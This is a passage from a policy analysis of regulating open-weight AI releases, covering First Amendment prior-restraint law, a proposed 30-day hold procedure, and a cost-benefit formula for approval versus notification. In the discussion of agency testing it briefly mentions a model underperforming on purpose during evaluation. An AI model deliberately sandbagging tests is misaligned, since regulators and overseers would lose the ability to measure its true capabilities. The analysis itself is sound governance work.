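Export controls don't fill this gap because they govern what leaves the United States and can't stop model weights from coming in. They can stop an American developer from sending unpublished weights abroad, and restrictions on sales of advanced chips can make it slower and more expensive for a Chinese laboratory to train its next model.

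The Commerce Department has a separate power over technology from countries it considers adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, as well as updates to copies Americans already had. The ban worked well because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A similar order could remove a hosted Chinese model from the American market. It would do much less against downloaded weights, which keep working without any contact with the developer.

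An American approval requirement would protect people only to the extent that an American release would have been more dangerous than the models already available from abroad. Open models take three to eight months to catch up with the best American hosted models. If a company proposed to publish one of those hosted models, a refusal would keep its abilities out of general circulation for about that long, and maintainers of vulnerable software could use the time to repair it.

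## Free-speech law and the effect of a regulator's silence

An American law requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge that no chemical company can bring. A developer could argue that publishing weights is speech. If the courts agreed, Congress might not be able to copy the approval rules it wrote for drugs and chemicals, because free-speech law has its own rule for a regulator's silence, under which a late decision favours the speaker.

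### Permission to publish as a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government bar on speech before it happens, such as a court order against printing an article or a rule against showing films without a licence. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. They are more willing to let the government punish unlawful speech afterwards, when a judge can see what the speaker published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, wrote that he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

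Free-speech law's preference for punishing publication afterward rather than blocking it beforehand suits newspapers better than model weights. A fine would not remove the copies people had already downloaded, so the government would argue that it has to act before release or not at all.

A licensing rule can be a prior restraint even if officials approve nearly every application, because nobody may speak without approval. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, treats the licensing of AI models as a textbook example of prior restraint. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, supervised the paper.

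In 1979 the government did win a federal court order barring the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark doubts that the case would help the government much in a case about AI, because the judge knew what a hydrogen bomb could do and nobody had shown that AI could cause comparable destruction. The evidence on cyberattacks has become stronger since he wrote, most clearly with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but the evidence in biology still comes mostly from tests.

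### What the encryption cases decided

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software, and posting a program online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the program or the paper describing it, so he sued.

In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein. It held that his source code, the text that programmers write, was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected to the licensing procedure. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline.

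The decision now has no legal force. The court withdrew it to rehear the case, but before the rehearing the government settled and let Bernstein post his program (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Other courts still cite its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that encryption source code is speech, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. A year later, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

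### Whether weights are speech

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that these cases do not extend to weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that tell a computer what to do. Even an expert cannot learn what a model "means" by reading them. He compares weights to object code (the ones and zeros that a computer runs), which the Ninth Circuit panel expressly left out of its ruling. He also borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which is not speech even though handing one to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

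*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis 2024) takes the opposite view. Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, argues that weights are data and that the instructions are in the separate programs that use them. People can't read weights, but they can't read the pits on a CD either, and the music on it is still protected. He compares developers, who choose the texts a language model learns from and how much each one counts, to an editor compiling an anthology. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated compiling other people's speech as expression. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a law to be narrowly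 tailored to a compelling government interest.

Paradis has a good answer to the point about unreadable numbers, but his argument works best against a rule about a model's opinions, such as China's requirement that AI systems uphold socialist values. He accepts that the government has more room to regulate instructions. An agency that tests whether Larkspur's model can break into a network is concerned with what the weights make a computer do, so Rozenshtein has the better case on that kind of rule.

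Rozenshtein's exceptions matter more for open weights than he acknowledged in 2024. He conceded that a restriction might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, but thought this unlikely because most people use hosted models. Hugging Face could not rely on hosted models after its break-in. The Supreme Court has also protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, so an American who wanted to download Chinese weights might have a claim even though Moonshot AI would not.

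Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield favour regulation, but they write in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that they do not claim weights have "no First Amendment dimension at all". Trevino and Nikolich (2026) conclude in *Securing the Weights* that weights are predominantly functional, so sharing them is conduct. On the other side, CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, told NTIA that the First Amendment might require the government to tailor any action on open models. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its broader case partly on the public's right to information, though it notes that the court in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI refused to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds. The Supreme Court has not ruled on weights.

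### The safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*

In 1962 Maryland was one of four states that still required film-makers or cinemas to show films to a censor first. Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, deliberately showed an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution without submitting it, according to the Free Speech Center's *Freedman v. Maryland*. The state convicted him. In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction unanimously. Maryland could require people to submit films in advance, but only with three safeguards:

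1. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court to stop the film. Any restraint before the judge rules may only keep things as they are, for the shortest time practicable.
2. The censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The Supreme Court later relaxed these rules for licences that do not involve judging particular works. In a 1990 case on sexually oriented businesses in Dallas, the lead opinion still required a quick decision and prompt court review, but did not require the city to start the lawsuit. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Court upheld a similar ordinance that relied on a state's ordinary court procedures. It has also held that permit rules unrelated to the content of speech, such as those for large events in a park, do not need the Freedman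 safeguards.

### How an approval rule conflicts with the safeguards

Suppose Congress passed a law for weights modelled on the chemicals law since 2016, under which an undecided application stays blocked. Larkspur files on 1 March without the fine-tuning test, and the agency has 90 days. The law would break the Freedman rules at each stage:

1. The agency notices the missing test. Under the chemicals law, too little information is reason enough for an order. Under *Freedman* the agency has to prove its case, so a gap in the evidence hurts the agency.
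2. The 90 days end without a decision. The chemicals law keeps the company waiting. *Freedman* would have required the agency to be in court already or to let Larkspur publish.
3. Someone has to sue. Under the approval rule Larkspur would have to complain of unreasonable delay, and it would have no refusal to challenge because the agency had not refused anything. *Freedman* puts the burden of suing on the agency.
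4. A judge takes the case. Ordinary suits over delay can take many months, while *Freedman* demands a prompt final ruling.

*Freedman* therefore allows only a notify-and-object regime in which the agency objects in court. The 1976 chemicals law came close, because a company could object to a proposed order and force the EPA to ask a judge for an injunction. Whether Congress must follow that design for model weights depends on how the courts classify the weights.

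| What a court might decide | Test the law must pass | Can an undecided application stay blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights is not speech | Ordinary administrative law | Yes |
| It is speech, but the law targets what a model can do, whatever it expresses | Intermediate scrutiny: the law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary | Perhaps, if the standards are clear and courts can review delay |
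| It is speech, and the law targets its content | Strict scrutiny and the Freedman safeguards | No |

A single statute might fall into two of these rows. Mark points out that safety tests usually judge text, and a rule against models that explain how to make a pathogen looks like a rule about content. A rule against models that can take over a computer looks more like a rule about conduct. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval for advanced models, could face both arguments.

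### Building in the safeguards before the courts decide

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any regime for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. Mark similarly thinks lawmakers should assume a high level of protection, so that a court does not undo the system once it is operating. He lists clear standards for approval and denial, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The reviews of 2026 would not meet the first requirement, because the administration published no standards for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

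If Congress adopts these protections and the courts later decide that weights are not speech, Congress will have given up an approval regime that it was free to adopt. It would have to weigh that against the risk that, without the protections, a court strikes down the whole law and leaves no review at all.

Mark is fairly optimistic that licensing could survive even strict scrutiny. He relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful activities, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. He argues that a dangerous open model would likewise be a resource for dangerous people. But the Court in *Holder* was concerned with help given directly to known groups and left people free to speak independently, so the case applies much less well to a developer that publishes weights to the whole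 world.

Under recent Supreme Court decisions, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress to regulate a matter of great economic or political significance, and Mark concludes that no agency has clear authority to restrict open weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, also sees only a narrow path for federal regulation. Writing clear standards would also take time. By Mark's account, White House review can take up to 90 days before an agency proposes a rule and another 90 before it issues the final one. Public comment between the two reviews takes 30 to 180 days. The whole process can take seven months to a year, long enough for open models to catch up with closed ones. Congress could shorten it by exempting the agency from White House review.

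### A hold that lapses unless the agency goes to court

Suppose Congress wanted a pause before every powerful open-weight release that would also satisfy *Freedman*. It could write this procedure:

1. Larkspur files the exact weights and the results of every test on a published list. The agency has three working days to name anything missing from the list.
2. A complete file starts an automatic hold of 30 days.
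3. By the end of the hold, the agency must clear the release or ask a federal court to block it. If it does neither, Larkspur may publish.
4. If the agency sues, the hold continues for up to ten days, until a judge decides whether to extend it. The court must give its final decision within 60 days.

The length of the hold is the easiest part to compare with past cases. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago film ordinance that let the city take 50 days or more before going to court. In 1971 it upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading into it a limit of 14 days to start a case and 60 to finish it. A 30-day hold falls between the 14 days allowed in the customs case and the 50 rejected in the film case. The government could argue that testing a model takes longer than watching a film, but a court that applied the film cases strictly would be unlikely to accept 90 days.

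The required tests raise a harder question. *Freedman* lets the government demand the film, which costs the exhibitor almost nothing, but a worst-case test like OpenAI's could cost a developer a great deal. A court might see that as a burden on speech, especially for a university. This is another reason to require the test only for models that score near or above the best open ones. The list of tests would also have to be fixed. Otherwise the agency could keep calling the file incomplete, as the FDA did with thalidomide, and *Freedman* was meant to prevent that kind of open-ended delay.

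Under this rule, the developer has to produce the evidence, but the agency still has to prove the danger. Once the file was complete, any remaining doubt would count in Larkspur's favour.

To win in court, the agency would need test results from a version of Larkspur's own model altered as an attacker would alter it, and it would have to judge those results by thresholds set beforehand. It would need experts to explain how the results could lead to serious harm. It would also have to show that stopping the release would make a difference. If people could already download an equally capable model, the restriction would achieve little. The government's case against *The Progressive* collapsed for much the same reason. Finally, the agency would have to explain why a milder measure, such as some months of hosted access before release, would not be enough. If its tests were classified, the judge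 would have to review them in private.

CAISI spent three weeks on GLM-5.2, so the agency could probably repeat the standard tests within the hold, but it would depend on the developer's worst-case test. It could not block a release based on guesses about future tools or a suspicion that the model had underperformed on purpose. The hybrid would therefore stop only models with demonstrated dangerous abilities, while an approval regime could also hold back those merely suspected of having them.

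The agency might still have power even if it had to sue. The EPA worked under a similar requirement before 2016, and companies usually agreed to terms instead of fighting an order. But those companies could not sell the product under review until they settled. A developer already selling hosted access to the same model can afford to fight, so the agency would have to be ready to argue its case in court.

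The statute would also need a rule for appeals. If a judge refused to block the release, Larkspur could publish within minutes, and a higher court that disagreed could not recall the copies already downloaded. Congress could extend the hold by a few days so the agency could ask an appeals court for an emergency order.

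## When approval is worth its delay: a worked calculation

Even if the courts let Congress choose freely, both regimes do harm when the agency is late. Approval keeps a harmless model off the market, and notification lets a dangerous one out. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, and their work leads to a short formula for comparing the two harms.

### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

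Two papers explain why irreversible steps deserve extra caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land when its value in a natural state was uncertain. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

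OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cleared land is worth $120 million. The standing forest has a 40% chance of being worth $200 million and a 60% chance of being worth $20 million, an average of $92 million, so an owner who compares averages will clear it. But suppose a year of study would reveal the forest's true value, and waiting would cost $10 million in lost crops. An owner who waits keeps the forest if it is worth $200 million and otherwise clears it for $110 million, an average of $146 million. Waiting is therefore worth $26 million more than clearing at once, a gain economists call quasi-option value, or option value for short.

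Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that nobody gains by postponing a decision if they learn nothing in the meantime. An agency that leaves a model in a queue for a year without testing it gives up that year's benefits and gets no information in return.

Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that this strengthens the case for some development, but they reply that research can often proceed separately, since biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone felling the trees. NTIA warned that the evidence for restricting an AI model might likewise appear only after its release. A worst-case test and a period of hosted access can supply much of that evidence before the weights are published, though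 neither can show everything that strangers will build with them.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage rule based on this kind of learning. The regulator first permits a release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or withdraw the system. They find that a tax on expected harm would work less well, because the regulator cannot see the developer's private beliefs about its system's risk. In their analysis, trials are valuable when deployment is reversible, so a trial of an open-weight model would have to use a hosted version.

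### Making developers pay afterwards

A government could let developers publish without review and make them pay for any harm. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

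Developers usually know their models better than officials do, which favours liability, but they may be unable to pay for the harm they cause or may never be sued for it, which favours regulation. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, an expected cost of $500 million. If the developer has only $5 billion, and victims could trace the harm to its model half the time, it expects to pay $25 million, which gives it far too little reason to be careful. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both systems together is generally better, since regulators know too little about the risk and firms often escape paying for it.

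### Economic models of approval

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) presents a basic model in which a regulator can block an activity at the start, or allow it, see its effects and then order the company to undo it at the company's expense. The paper shows that the regulator should block the activity only if both the expected effect is harmful and the cost of undoing it later is above a threshold.

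They also warn that a company may deliberately make an activity harder to undo. Their example is Facebook, which made a break-up harder when it began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's after buying WhatsApp. A developer worried that officials might shut down its hosted model could do the same by publishing the weights.

The regulator in that model learns nothing until the activity begins. *Research and the Approval Process* (Emeric Henry, not the Henry of the 1974 paper, and Ottaviani, 2019) instead studies a company that pays for research to persuade a regulator, which then makes an irreversible decision. The company keeps testing while approval seems likely enough to justify the expense, and gives up when it doesn't. A stricter standard therefore lets through fewer harmful products but also makes companies abandon more good ones.

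A regulator that does not pay for the tests tends to ask for too many. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the regulator commits to a standard in advance than if it can always ask for more, as the FDA could under the 1938 Act. This finding supports publishing test lists and thresholds before developers file, which the White House did not do in 2026.

They also find that if research or delay is costly enough, society may do best by letting the company decide when to stop testing. Their historical example is the early drug market, in which companies sold what they liked and doctors decided whether to prescribe it. That result applies poorly to model weights because the victims of a cyberattack cannot refuse the model that the attacker used, the way a patient or doctor can refuse a doubtful drug.

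Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add a second stage, in which the regulator can withdraw a product after bad news. They recommend lenient approval, without liability, when a good product brings society large benefits that its maker does not capture, as a vaccine does in an epidemic. Open weights fit that description, because researchers and rival companies get much of the benefit free. But in their model the regulator can limit the harm from lenient approval by withdrawing the product, and an agency could not withdraw published weights.

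### A formula for the choice

Suppose an agency reviews a share q of notices on time. In those cases both regimes give the same result, since the agency can stop a release under either. In the remaining 1 − q, the developer releases the weights without a review under notification but waits D months for one under approval. The other quantities are below, with illustrative values chosen for easy calculation, not as estimates for any real model.

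| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 1% |
| s | Chance that a review catches a dangerous model | 0.6 |
| r | Share of the harm that recall can undo | 0 for open weights, 0.9 for a hosted model |
| c | Share of the harm that would happen anyway through other models | 0 at first, then 0.5 |
| H | Harm from a dangerous release | $50 billion |
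| B | Benefit of a harmless model per month | $50 million |
| D | Delay under approval | 3 months |
| f | Chance that the agency wrongly refuses a harmless model | 0 at first, then 5% |
| V | Value lost by a wrong refusal | $1 billion |

Approval gains something only if the model is dangerous and the review catches it, which has probability p × s. Stopping the release then prevents only part of H, because recall would have undone some of the harm and other models would have caused some of it anyway. The expected gain in each late case is therefore p × s × (1 − r) × (1 − c) × H.

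A model is harmless with probability 1 − p. In that case, the public loses B for each of the D months of delay, plus V if the regulator wrongly refuses the model, which happens with probability f. The expected loss is (1 − p) × (B × D + f × V).

Both amounts arise only in late cases, so averaging over all notices multiplies each by 1 − q. That factor cancels, and approval is better when:

p × s × (1 − r) × (1 − c) × H > (1 − p) × (B × D + f × V)

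The share of reviews that finish on time therefore affects how much the choice matters, but not which regime is better. If approval is worth $150 million in each late case, it is worth an average of $15 million per notice when the agency finishes 90% of reviews on time, and $135 million when it finishes 10% on time.

The cancellation assumes that late files are no more dangerous than others and that the agency is late equally often under both regimes. If the worrying files take longest, p should be the chance of danger among late files, which would favour approval. Under notification, officials can stop a release only by acting in time, so they have more reason to be punctual, as Frances Kelsey had when reviewing thalidomide.

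### Working through the figures

For an open-weight model with no substitutes, approval prevents an expected 0.01 × 0.6 × $50 billion = $300 million of harm. Approval costs 0.99 × $50 million × 3 = $148.5 million, so it is worth the delay.

If the same model is hosted and a shutdown can undo 90% of the harm, approval prevents only $30 million of harm for the same cost, and notification is much better.

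| Case | Harm prevented | Cost of approval | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, no substitutes | $300 million | $148.5 million | 6.1 months |
| Hosted model | $30 million | $148.5 million | 0.6 months |
| Open weights, half the harm would happen anyway | $150 million | $148.5 million | 3.0 months |
| Open weights, no substitutes, 5% wrong refusals | $300 million | $198 million | 5.1 months |
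| Open weights, half the harm would happen anyway, 5% wrong refusals | $150 million | $198 million | 2.0 months |

If other models would cause half the harm anyway, the two regimes are almost equally good. Adding a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a model worth $1 billion raises the cost of approval to $198 million, which makes notification the better choice. If no other model would cause the harm, approval is still better.

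The result also depends on how well the review detects dangerous models. In the first case, approval stops being worthwhile if the chance of catching one falls below about 0.3. If the agency had no useful test, it could only ban the model or allow it, and it should allow it because the expected benefit of 0.99 × $1 billion exceeds the expected harm of $500 million. As Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out, an irreversible release can still be worth permitting.

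### Choosing a value for c

The share of harm that would happen anyway is harder to estimate than the formula suggests, partly because it differs between attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, measures marginal risk as the delay that withholding a model causes each kind of actor. A well-funded group may already have a substitute while an amateur has none. If well-funded groups would cause 60% of the harm and could do 80% of theirs with other models, while amateurs could do only 5% of theirs, c is 0.5 overall. Withholding the model would then mostly prevent harm by amateurs.

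Open models have been catching up with the best hosted ones within three to eight months. Suppose a dangerous model would cause its harm evenly over two years, and an equally capable open model will appear after six months. Refusing the release then prevents only a quarter of the harm, so c is 0.75 and approval prevents $75 million of harm, half of what the delay costs. Approval would prevent more harm if defenders used the six months to repair the software that attackers would target, because the later model would then do less damage.

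The same substitutes also reduce the cost of delay, because researchers and companies lose less by waiting for a new model if they can already download one nearly as good. If half the harm would happen anyway and half the monthly benefit is also available elsewhere, a three-month delay costs about $74 million. Approval, which prevents $150 million of harm, is then clearly better again. Counting substitutes when estimating the harm but ignoring them when estimating the benefits biases the comparison against approval.

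### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats s as fixed, but the regime affects what evidence developers produce. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can spend resources on looking for harms or on finishing its product. If the regulator will allow a product whose harm is unknown, the company has no reason to look, because finding harm can only bring a fine. A regulator that can ban a product without proof of harm can give the company a reason to look, provided that the fines for known harms are low enough to leave some profit.

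Their regulator acts only once a product is on sale, but a developer waiting for approval has a similar incentive. Larkspur would run its missing fine-tuning test if that shortened the wait. If such tests raised the chance of catching a dangerous model from 0.6 to 0.8, approval in the first case would prevent $400 million of harm. If they also cut the delay to two months, the cost would fall to $99 million.

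Political pressure can lower s, when a company with friends in government gets a dangerous model approved, or raise f, when a company that has quarrelled with officials has a harmless model refused. Under notification, a friend in office only has to make sure the agency does nothing until the deadline. Under approval, somebody has to sign a decision, which is easier to trace. But approval also lets hostile officials punish a company simply by not answering.

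The largest uncertainty is in p and H. In the first case, approval is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about one in 200. Experts could reasonably disagree over whether it is one in 1,000 or one in ten. At those values, approval prevents $30 million or $3 billion of harm, while its cost stays between $135 million and $150 million. H is as uncertain, and a small chance of an extreme disaster can dominate its average. A 1% chance that the harm would be $5 trillion instead of $50 billion roughly doubles H. The formula therefore cannot settle a disagreement about the danger, but it shows how large the disagreement must be to change the choice of regime.

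Finally, the delay D grows every year if the agency is understaffed. Suppose it receives 24 files a year and can review 20. The queue grows by four files a year, so after two and a half years a new developer has to wait six months for the ten files ahead of it, which is about the longest delay worth accepting in the first case. After five years the wait is a year, and approval has an expected cost of $594 million for each model reviewed, against $300 million of expected harm prevented. The EPA's shortage is worse, as most of the chemical notices pending there in May 2026 were more than a year old. Extra staff would be cheap by comparison, since at these figures each month cut from the review of one harmless model is worth $50 million.
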